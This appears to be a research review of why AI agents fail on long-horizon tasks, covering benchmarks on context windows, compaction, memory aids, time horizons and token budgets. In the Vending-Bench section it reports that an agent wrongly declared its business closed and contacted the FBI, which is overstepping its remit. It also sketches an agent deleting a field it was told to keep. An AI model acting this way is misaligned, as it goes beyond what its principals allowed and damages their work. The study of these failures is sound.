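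The step limit is a less convincing explanation for the main sudden drop. GPT-4o-mini solved 46% of the size-20 puzzles with one condition per subgoal in the same harness, so the limit did not make such puzzles impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5 could still have run out of steps if it took less direct routes. Ruling this out would require giving the model more steps at sizes 14 and 15, where the drop occurs.

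Limits on reply length may also cause a sudden drop in success. The agent had to write out the complete state at every step, so larger puzzles required longer replies. Each reply had a maximum length, and each attempt had a total allowance of 80,000 output tokens, or about 670 per call over 40 steps. A record that no longer fitted could lose several facts at once, and success would then collapse at a particular puzzle size even if the model could still follow the puzzle. Song and Cai say that the harness rarely replaced an unreadable reply with a default one and that these replacements did not affect their main results, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the test with larger allowances would check it directly.

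The comparison between models is less precise than it appears. Song and Cai define a model's critical size as the size at which it solves half the puzzles that have one condition per subgoal. The table gives this size for four models and their success rates in two cells of the grid. The rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are calculated from the effect sizes in the paper.

| Model | Critical size | Success at size 10, 6 conditions | Success at size 20, 1 condition |
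|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | below 10 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | about 80% | about 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 58% | 46% |

GPT-4o-mini has the largest critical size, although it is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o and more than a year older than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o did best on the smaller, more interdependent puzzles but much worse than GPT-4o-mini on the larger ones. The order of the critical sizes therefore doesn't follow the models' general ability, although according to the paper, stronger models move the boundary without removing it. How well each model works with this harness may matter as much as its general ability.

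Only Claude Haiku 4.5's critical size comes from tests at neighbouring sizes. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini match a straight line drawn between their results at sizes 10 and 20, so the true crossing point could be anywhere between those sizes for GPT-4o and probably for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also declined more gradually. With one condition per subgoal, its success rate was 99% at size 5, 92% at size 10, 46% at size 20 and 0% at size 40. The drop between sizes 10 and 20 is larger than compounding allows if the amount of work doubles, but without tests in between, we can't tell whether success fell at a single point.

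### Length or the amount to track

Song and Cai conclude that the amount the agent must track causes the collapse in success, and that the horizon matters only because the agent needs enough steps to finish. Their evidence on the horizon is weaker than this suggests, because they varied how many steps the agent was allowed, not how many the puzzle required.

Larger puzzles also had more subgoals (two at size 5, three at size 10, four at size 20 and six at size 40), so the required length rose with size. But compounding over one additional subgoal can hardly explain a fall from 100% to 0%. The additional rooms, containers and objects seem more likely to be the cause, either because the model lost track of them or because its record of them became too long for the harness. Varying the number of available actions made almost no difference, while hiding part of the state reduced success to zero.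 These results also suggest that keeping an accurate record was the main difficulty.

Zhao's arithmetic experiments separated length from the amount of material more directly. Qwen3-8B did worse on the same opening steps, mainly because the prompt contained longer lists of numbers. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, far too few to fill a context window. For a second open reasoning model, the lists accounted for about half the loss, and asking for more steps also hurt performance. Zhao found the same kind of loss when the expressions didn't depend on one another, so it doesn't require a chain of dependent steps.

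Zhao's experiments show that extra material can make the same steps harder, but they compare only two lengths, so they can't show whether there is a threshold. Mittal's reference and ledger tasks also suggest that steps get harder when there is more to track. Success fell most slowly on the reference task, where the strongest models had to follow only one variable, and faster on the ledger task, with its several balances. However, it fell fastest on the cipher task, where the agent tracks only a short piece of text but a single wrong edit ruins everything after it.

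The tool-use task is the best evidence that length alone can produce a sudden drop. The agent needs to know only where it is in the chain and how many links remain, yet Qwen2.5-72B's success collapsed between 8 and 16 steps. But in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could keep a running total over more than 2,000 additions, so thousands of steps don't necessarily cause a collapse when the model has only one number to remember. Either the absence of tools in that task or GPT-5's much greater strength could explain the better result.

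Results from newer models show that the harness can change the shape of the decline. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing programs that simulate machines with up to 13 stages, each of which has to set off the next. When Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the program without a coding harness, its scores dropped sharply at about five stages. They declined more gradually when the same model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, so the sharp drop can't be a fixed property of the model. GPT-6 Astra's decline was also more gradual. An AI judge scored the machines, and the shortest had four stages, so the results show little of how the model did before the drop. Adding stages also increases both the amount of work and the number of parts to fit together.

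There is therefore more evidence that sudden drops come from how much an agent has to track than from the number of steps. However, the clearest case is one small model in one puzzle, and limits on its replies may have contributed. When there is little to track, success more often declines roughly as compounding predicts, with the tool-use task as the main exception. For the shop's manager, the number of files, column names and unfinished changes an agent has to track would then be a better warning sign than the number of edits. The agent might safely handle a long series of separate renames but could fail at a shorter migration with many connected parts.

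## Whether larger context windows prevent the failures

A larger context window only keeps more text available to the model, so how much it helps an agent on long tasks depends on why the agent was failing.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose the shop's accounting program still reads the old name field. At the start of the migration, the manager tells the coding agent to leave that field alone until the accountants switch to a new program. When the agent finishes, the accounting program prints invoices without names. The table lists four possible reasons.

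| Cause | What happened in the migration | Effect of a larger window |
|---|---|---|
| Information cut off | The harness summarised the conversation, the summary left out the instruction, and the agent deleted the field | Helps, because the instruction stays in view |
| Information visible but ignored | The instruction was still in the window, above 150,000 tokens of test logs, but the agent deleted the field anyway | Doesn't help by itself, and leaves room for more logs |
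| The agent's own errors in view | The agent had wrongly noted that the accountants had already switched, and it kept relying on the note | May hurt, because the wrong note stays in view for longer |
| Damage already done | An early edit filled the old field with blanks, and the agent had no backup | None, because the names are gone |

HORIZON's categories of memory limitation and catastrophic forgetting correspond to the first two causes, and the planted-error experiment by Sinha and colleagues is evidence for the third. The causes can also combine. If a summary leaves out the early edit that blanked the field, the agent has damaged data and no record of what damaged it.

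The harness can also limit how much context a model receives. In *SkillHorizon*, for example, the harness starts compaction long before the input reaches the model's capacity, so a model with a larger window would receive no more context unless someone also raised the compaction threshold.

### Changing only the window

Few experiments change the context window while keeping the model and tasks the same. The clearest recent one is in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's Seed research group. Its tasks include scientific data analysis, large software projects and mathematical proofs. An agent works for 12 hours, repeatedly submitting its work and getting feedback. Its score is its best result so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

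The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of these tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve. For comparison, the same model's average score on all 134 tasks rose by 5.6 points between the fourth hour and the twelfth. The larger window therefore gave a useful advantage, even though both versions could store their progress in files and notes.

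The gap narrowed slightly as the runs went on. It should have widened if the smaller window had caused the agent to lose more and more of what it needed. However, the scoring may hide some of the effect because each agent keeps its best score. An agent that lost track of its task in the tenth hour would stop improving but wouldn't lose any points.

An older experiment had the opposite result. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business by emailing suppliers, stocking the machine and setting prices. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the most recent 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history, and the agents given more history made less money.

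Backlund and Petersson ran each version only five times, and results varied widely. With the standard 30,000 tokens, two of GPT-4o mini's five runs increased the value of the business and the other three failed early. One or two unlucky runs could have changed the ranking. Both experiments' results may also be right, since Claude Opus 4.8 may be able to use a long history that would only distract GPT-4o mini.

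### When the memory fills in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* also lets us check whether agents fail when their memory fills up. The harness gave every model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although the models could take in between 100,000 and 2 million. Once the history exceeded 30,000 tokens, the oldest messages dropped out as new ones arrived. The table shows the average simulated day on which this began and the average day on which sales stopped.

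| Model | Memory full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 51 | day 102 |
| o3-mini | day 52 | day 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | day 57 | day 71 |
| GPT-4o | day 50 | day 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 47 | day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 33 | day 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 111 | day 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 9 | day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 32 | day 8 |

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the two columns and concluded that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits. But if one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded, the correlation is 0.81.

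That higher figure doesn't show that a full memory causes failure either. A model that writes more per simulated day fills its memory and reaches the benchmark's 2,000-message limit in fewer days. The two dates would therefore tend to correlate even if memory made no difference.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling long before their memory was full, so lost messages can't explain their failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued for another 51 days after its memory filled, so filling its memory didn't stop it immediately. But it might have lost something important later, since old messages kept dropping out.

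In the transcripts, the failures seem to have a different cause, which is a mistaken belief about deliveries. Suppliers emailed an expected delivery date, and agents often assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When restocking the machine failed, they tried to solve the wrong problem instead of checking again later. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed, then reported the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A larger window would not have corrected the mistaken belief.

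In another run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Its 30,000-token memory would soon have contained little except these failed calls. They seem to have led the agent to keep repeating the error, though nobody tested whether clearing the history would have stopped it.

Agents in the second version of the benchmark rarely collapse in this way. Axel Backlund says in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that models now survive the full simulated year "all the time". *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the newer version, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming, and a run length of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Such a run must overflow the window many times, so a full window no longer ends the business. The newer version also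 has a better harness and tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement may not come entirely from stronger models. An agent can also survive the year without running the business well.

### What compaction loses

Even a million tokens may be too few for the longest tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting the Kubernetes server-management system in another programming language. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs. Eight of the 13 had million-token windows, but none completed more than 30% of its attempts.

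The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, but they didn't need windows that large. The harness sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every call, so the total counts the same text many times. The models wrote about 0.5% of the tokens.

In the open-source harness Terminus 2, 8.9% of runs without compaction passed, while all 71 runs with compaction failed. If each of those 71 runs had independently had an 8.9% chance of passing, all of them would have failed only about one time in 750. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although repeated runs on the same project aren't independent.

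Compaction may still not be the cause. Hard projects and runs that were already going badly both produce long conversations that need summaries. The models in Terminus 2 also had context windows ranging from 197,000 to 1 million tokens, so those with smaller windows would need summaries much earlier, and they might be weaker for unrelated reasons.

To partly control for project difficulty, Desai and colleagues compared runs on the same project. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%, so heavy token use alone was only weakly related to failure. The comparison still mixes different models and harnesses, and it doesn't test compaction.

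A better test would stop a run partway through, replace its history with a summary, and let the agent continue from the same point. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) closely follows this design. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted one successful run of each after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. One of 12 models then condensed the history to about a tenth of its length, and an agent tried to finish the task using the original request and the summary. The same agent finished all tasks of a given type, so differences in success reflected the summaries.

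On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, but with those the agent completed only 68.5%. Some summaries left out earlier work, so the agent repeated it and ran out of actions. Others stated a tentative finding as fact, and the agent stopped too early.

The timing of the interruption had opposite effects on web searches and programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when they had a summary, averaged over the 12 models.

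| What the agent had | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Programming, original code without summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Programming, partly finished code without summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming, partly finished code with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Agents searching the web keep their findings mostly in the conversation, so a later summary has more to preserve than it does for a programming agent, which saves much of its progress in the code. When the interruption came after 75% of the actions, an agent with no summary completed 71.9% of the tasks from the partly finished code. For the shop's migration, losing the conversation might therefore do less harm than it seems if the code already contains the new columns. But the agent could still lose the manager's instruction about the old field,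 because the code might contain no trace of it.

These figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary compaction. The programming runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too few to need a summary in practice. At the earliest interruption, the summary had to condense about 2,300 tokens into the equivalent of 230. The agent was also allowed no more actions than the original run had needed from that point, so a single detour could make it fail. The experiment does show that a heavily compressed summary can lose or distort important information, even when a leading model writes it.

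*T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a command line, describes a mismatch between two length settings that caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The harness kept only a short fragment of the history instead, so agents repeated work they had already completed, which raised the average number of turns from 22 to 30.

### More text in view

Keeping everything in the context window avoids these losses only if the model can still use the older text. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about records of a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon by guessing others and learning how each differs from it. A question may ask, for example, how often a certain value appeared or which Pokémon still fits all the clues. The record contains every fact needed to answer.

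The records ranged from 32,000 tokens to several million. Grok-4.1 kept an average score above 50 out of 100 at 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started well but declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. At 1 million, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40. The open models scored close to zero at that length. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact limits are probably outdated. But the results show that models with million-token windows can differ greatly in how well they use them.

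A longer record may also contain more clues to combine or more values to count. Fang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the number of tokens a model must consider to answer the question, rather than to the total length. They also compared two arrangements of similar total length. In one, the game's search tool gave short answers over many turns. In the other, it returned long lists over fewer turns. Models were better at counting the game's responses when there were fewer turns, but better at finding duplicates in the tool's output when the lists were short. Since the total length was similar, the arrangement must have mattered.

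The models also answered questions about a finished record that a program had generated. They didn't have to act on their answers or deal with the consequences of their own earlier decisions. In the household experiment by Wang, An and colleagues, a small model did have to act, and even a few neutral turns lowered its success. Extra text can therefore hurt performance long before the window is full.

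Experiments with agents that operate a computer through screenshots show the trade-off most clearly. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tested one agent on 93 tasks that each involved several applications. The agent scored best when the harness kept the last three screenshots. Keeping only the latest screenshot lowered its score by 6.6 percentage points, and keeping all lowered it by 5.5. Each version ran only once, so chance could explain part of either difference.

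An example in *SCALECUA* (2026) suggests why both extremes can fail. A 9-billion-parameter model had to save blog articles as PDF files, each named after its article. It attempted the task eight times with each number of screenshots.

| Screenshots kept | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 |
| 5 | 7 of 8 |
| 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 15 | 0 of 8 |

With one screenshot, the agent saved the articles but forgot to name them correctly. With eight or more, it got stuck in loops, which *SCALECUA* attributes to distraction by old screenshots. The researchers picked this task to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how common such extreme differences are.

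A larger window and a more selective history can also work together. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out long web searches. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the model gave a valid answer 99.88% of the time, compared with 66.97% with a limit of 64,000. It also did worse when the harness kept every search result in full than when the harness trimmed the results but kept the model's reasoning. *LexiHorizon* trained each version under its own limit, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing a finished model's window. But they suggest that the extra space helped mainly because the harness didn't fill it with old search results.

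### What shortening the history removes

Mittal's study tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text. Each model worked through the same steps of the ledger, reference and cipher tasks in three ways. In the first, it received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the second, the harness gave it the current state and only part of the earlier conversation. In the third, it received all the instructions in one prompt.

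Mittal measured how much the logarithm of the odds of success fell each time the number of steps doubled. A slope of −0.44 means that each doubling multiplies the odds by e^(−0.44), or about 0.64. The last column applies the slopes to a hypothetical model that succeeds 90% of the time on two steps.

| Condition | Slope | Odds multiplied by | Success at 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | −0.44 | 0.64 | 61% |
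| Shortened history | −0.69 | 0.50 | 36% |
| All steps in one prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 | 65% |

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents given the full history had the highest success rate at every task length. With all steps in one prompt, success started lower and declined about as fast, and the small difference in slope could easily be chance. With a shortened history, success declined more steeply, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. The paper concludes that the number of steps causes the failures, not the length of the context.

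The results show that cutting the history in this way hurts performance. But they don't isolate the effect of context length, because the shortened version also removed the model's own earlier reasoning, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of related work. If the model had written down how it calculated an account balance, for example, removing that text would leave less to distract it but also make it harder to notice a mistake or continue the calculation. The harm from losing this reasoning could outweigh the benefit of a shorter context, and Mittal's comparison would show only the net effect.

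The one-prompt version has a similar problem because it changes how often the model replies and what it writes along the way, as well as how the text is arranged. A cleaner test would keep all of the model's working and add neutral text of different lengths, or shorten the surrounding text without changing the working. The tasks were also too short to show what happens when an agent reaches its context limit, since thirty-two brief instructions don't come close to filling a modern window.

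### Notes and other memory aids

An agent can also store information outside its conversation and look it up later. One of the two harnesses in *Beyond pass@1* let the agent save notes and added all of them to the model's instructions on every turn. The study reports that, for each of the ten models, this either lowered partial scores on long tasks or made no difference. In a trial run with 19 tasks and a slightly different set of nine models, the notes lowered scores for five. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell the most, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mistral Nemo's rose by 0.05.

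The study suggests that writing notes used up steps that stronger models needed for the task. The notes also took up space in every later call, and each attempt had a limited number of input tokens. The agents already had their conversation history, so most of the notes would have repeated information still in the context window. Such notes might remind a model of a fact it wasn't using, but they couldn't restore lost information, because the harness hadn't removed any. The result is a reason not to add notes to every harness, but it provides little evidence on whether notes would help an agent whose history no longer fits.

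Fang and colleagues tested four memory systems that stored the record separately and gave the model only the parts that seemed relevant to each question. The same Qwen3 model mostly scored lower with these systems than with the full record. One system, MemoryOS, did slightly better than the full record at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as records grew. The guessing game is difficult for retrieval because missing a single clue can make the answer wrong, and the tool output consists of structured lists that the systems handled poorly.

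An agent that takes notes may not use them. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business to its scratchpad but never read one. Writing them may still have helped it think. Backlund and Petersson also found that agents with 10,000 tokens of memory didn't use their note-taking tools noticeably more than those with 60,000.

More recent systems let the agent search the stored history with programs. *Context as an Environment* (2026) proposes such a method and tests it on conversation histories of up to 10 million tokens. No current model can read that much at once, so an agent needs some form of external memory to handle it. The results from *EdgeBench* suggest that a large window still helps, because Claude Opus 4.8 gained several points from one even though it could already write notes and save its work in files.

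### Errors and damage that remain

Some failures have little to do with how much context the model can hold. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts at fixing software bugs in which the agent had found the right code but edited it badly. In 10.6% of them, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix early and then spoiled it with further changes. This happened about as often in short attempts as in long ones.

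Another pattern, in which the agent kept trying one edit after another, made up 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of attempts and 52.9% in the longest quarter. But as *Coherence Collapse* notes, the repeated edits probably made those attempts long. A larger window would let such an agent try more edits but wouldn't improve them.

Repetition was also common in *SWE-Marathon*. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. One agent made the same call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, runs with the longest streaks of identical calls passed 3.2% of the time, while those with the shortest passed 41.9%. Some agents may have repeated calls because a summary had removed the results, but an agent that makes the same call hundreds of times in a row usually still has the previous call in its context.

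Whether to clear the history in such cases depends on what else it contains. *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. On these tasks, keeping the earlier work and feedback did more good than harm. But the restarted agents lost their files as well as their conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversation contributed.

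ChainSWE separated the two for shorter sequences of bugs and found that keeping the conversation barely helped with problems that agents had already left in the code. Similarly, in the shop's migration, an agent with a perfect record of the edit that blanked the old name field would still need a backup to restore the names.

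## Whether stronger models and larger budgets remove the failures

A stronger model might never have blanked the old name field, and an agent with a larger budget might have had time to notice and repair the mistake. Wang, Bai and colleagues accept that some failures come from weak models but doubt that stronger models alone will be enough, because early planning errors spread to later steps and agents lose track of old instructions.

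HORIZON's results can't test this claim because they cover only two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and neither is a stronger version of the other. Both models are also old, and Claude 4 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 75 minutes on METR's original suite.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also observe that the gap between the two models narrows once success has collapsed. Compounding errors would produce the same pattern. If one model gets 98% of steps right and another gets 99%, their success rates differ by 25 percentage points on 70-step tasks but by less than five points on 300-step tasks, where both nearly always fail. The better model can still complete tasks about twice as long at the same success rate.

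### From an hour to a day

METR has the longest record of how stronger models do on longer tasks. The table shows some of its January 2026 estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
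| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). If all agents broke down at some fixed length, such as four hours of human work, the horizon would have stopped growing there. Growth has not obviously slowed. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on its expanded suite and 109 days on the original one.

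The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If those times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and METR would be underestimating the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

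By January the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks in METR's older suite, so small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimates more. When METR corrected its modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Early in 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. The 27-hour result doesn't refute this guess, because it comes from harder tasks.

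The result also applies only to work with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, models were weaker, though improving, at work that depends on judgment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has worked well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

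Slow feedback can also hurt an agent during a task. In the shop's migration, a failing test quickly shows the agent that a web page still requests the old field. But if the agent splits the names of customers with two family names in the wrong place, it may not find out until those customers complain. An agent that can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours when feedback is frequent may therefore manage only much shorter tasks without it.

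### Postponing a failure or removing it

A longer time horizon doesn't by itself show that stronger models have stopped failing in a distinct way on long tasks. Suppose a model passes 95% of tasks shorter than five hours and 10% of longer ones, and its successor has the same success rates for tasks shorter and longer than 100 hours. The horizon has grown twentyfold, which is a good reason to prefer the new model for a 20-hour task. But the new model's success rate still drops suddenly, at 100 hours instead of five.

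METR's best predictions came from a curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that progress mostly moves the curve to longer tasks without changing its shape. This fits compounding errors, since a lower error rate per step moves the whole curve. It also fits a breaking point that moves to longer tasks, although METR's smooth curve would hide an abrupt break.

To tell whether a failure has gone, researchers could use the horizon residual. In the earlier four-repair example, the separate stages predicted 41% success, but the agent completed only 10% of the whole tasks. Suppose a newer agent makes 95% of the separate repairs correctly instead of 80%:

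| Repairs in the task | Predicted success | Observed if the extra failures are gone | Observed if they are only postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| 17 | 42% | 42% | 10% |

The two possibilities are hard to distinguish on the four-repair task without hundreds of attempts, because the task is now short for this agent. Researchers would have to give the agent tasks with about 17 repairs, where the predicted success rate is again about 42%. If it completed 42% of them, the special difficulty of long tasks would be gone, at least up to that length. If it completed 10%, the difficulty would be as large as before but would begin at longer tasks.

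A stronger model may make few planning errors on a ten-step task only because it rarely fails there. It would be fairer to compare the types of failure on tasks where the old and new models fail about equally often, and check whether planning and memory errors still make up a larger share of failures there than on short tasks.

### What newer models have changed

Nobody seems to have made these comparisons across several generations of models, but some experiments give partial answers.

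Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, is the failure that better training has most plausibly removed. In the planted-error experiment by Sinha and colleagues, training models to reason removed the effect, but making them larger did not. However, the task used no tools, and its scoring gave models no credit for correcting their own mistakes, so the result may not extend to ordinary agents.

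The vending-machine agents also improved, and newer ones usually survive the simulated year. The better harness may explain part of this. The improvement could also mean that the models no longer derail, or that they would still derail in a run longer than a year.

Results from continuous programming are less encouraging. In SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs, GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better than the older GPT-5.5. The small gain is surprising, given how fast the share of tasks that models can complete in METR's tests has grown. A larger gain would also be expected if most of the decline comes from ordinary errors that block later fixes, as it seems to in ChainSWE, because a model that makes fewer mistakes should then improve quickly. Some of the remaining failures may not be caused by task length, since SlopCodeBench requires an agent to pass every old and new test,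 including tests of details it may have had to infer.

The puzzle with rooms and containers gives no clear evidence of progress. Models with greater general ability didn't consistently handle larger puzzles before their success collapsed, and nobody has published results from the same tests on the best models of late 2026.

### Larger token budgets

Some failures on long tasks happen only because the agent runs out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). It estimated 80% time horizons on narrow cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a hidden string in a vulnerable system. It counted an attempt as successful at a given token budget only if the agent succeeded before using that many tokens.

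| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

Raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, made the best models' horizon seven times as long. The newest models gained most, so progress over the previous year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These figures imply that the small budget was limiting the newer models, but that the best models of a year earlier would have gained little or nothing from more tokens because their failures had other causes.

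Agents in the cybersecurity tests had the advantage of feedback as well as more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, explains that the harness signalled whether an agent had completed the task, so an agent with tokens left could keep trying until it succeeded. This setup is realistic when an agent can check its own answer, but the shop's coding agent has no such signal if the tests miss its mistake.

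AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum tended to be higher for tasks that take people longer, but it varied a lot. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

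A benchmark that gives every task the same budget cuts off the longest tasks first. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that successful attempts at the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. If a task needs about 5 million tokens, ten attempts with 1 million each will probably all fail, while one attempt with 10 million may well succeed. The success rate on a single task can therefore rise steeply at a certain budget, even though the average over a benchmark rises smoothly because different tasks need different amounts.

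This makes failures at a fixed budget hard to interpret. SWE-Marathon runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens on projects that would take an expert at least 40 hours. That is less than the minimum for The Last Ones, which is at most half as long, so some agents may have stopped too early. But the two benchmarks involve different work, and the SWE-Marathon runs that used the most tokens did no better than those that used the fewest, so a larger budget might not have helped.

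The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak. A larger budget may therefore do little for the judgment tasks that METR found models do poorly on.

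McFadyen and colleagues also used their results to compare one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on questions that require no tools and worst on tasks in which the agent changes files or other parts of an environment, where continuing keeps the work already done. If an agent's own history did more harm than good, starting again should have helped on these tasks too. But the harness summarised the history whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens, so agents in long attempts didn't have all of their earlier text in context.

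AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of this could be chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of passing a task and each attempt it five times, the newer one will pass fewer attempts 38% of the time. But if some of the declines are real, newer models have lost some abilities while gaining others, so the change is more than a shift of the whole success curve to longer tasks.

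### Training on longer tasks

Training on long tasks can also make models stronger, but length itself makes this training harder. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, also from ICML 2026, used tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of required actions. As the number of actions grew, training became severely unstable. Agents rarely found a successful sequence, and it was hard to tell which actions had made an attempt succeed or fail.

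Suppose a model gets each action right 80% of the time, attempts a task eight times and receives a reward only for completing it.

| Actions required | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 15 | 4% | 75% |

If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model has no successful example to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves that in a simplified version of this situation, the number of attempts needed for a useful training signal grows exponentially with the number of steps. It recommends starting with short tasks and gradually moving to longer ones, which in that simplified setting works as well as rewarding every correct step.

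*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found the same loss of signal in practice. It made small random changes to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and measured how well each altered version solved Sudoku puzzles that required at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. On the longer puzzles, rewards were lower and differed less between versions, so it was harder to tell which changes to keep. Agents trained with a common form of reinforcement learning also learned to take more and more unnecessary turns, while those trained with the paper's method stayed close to the shortest solution.

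The ICML training study made training stable by reducing the number of decisions. In one version, the agent could use higher-level actions that each combined several steps. In another, the researchers divided the goal into subgoals. Both improved performance on long tasks in tests on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. For the shop's migration, the equivalent might be one reliable command that renames a field in every file, or a separate reward for finishing each layer of the software.

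Models trained with fewer decisions also did better than others on longer versions of the tasks that they had not seen in training. This suggests that some failures on long tasks come from how models are trained rather than from a fixed limit on what they can do. The result doesn't show that the failures disappear at every length, and fewer decisions also leave fewer chances for ordinary errors.

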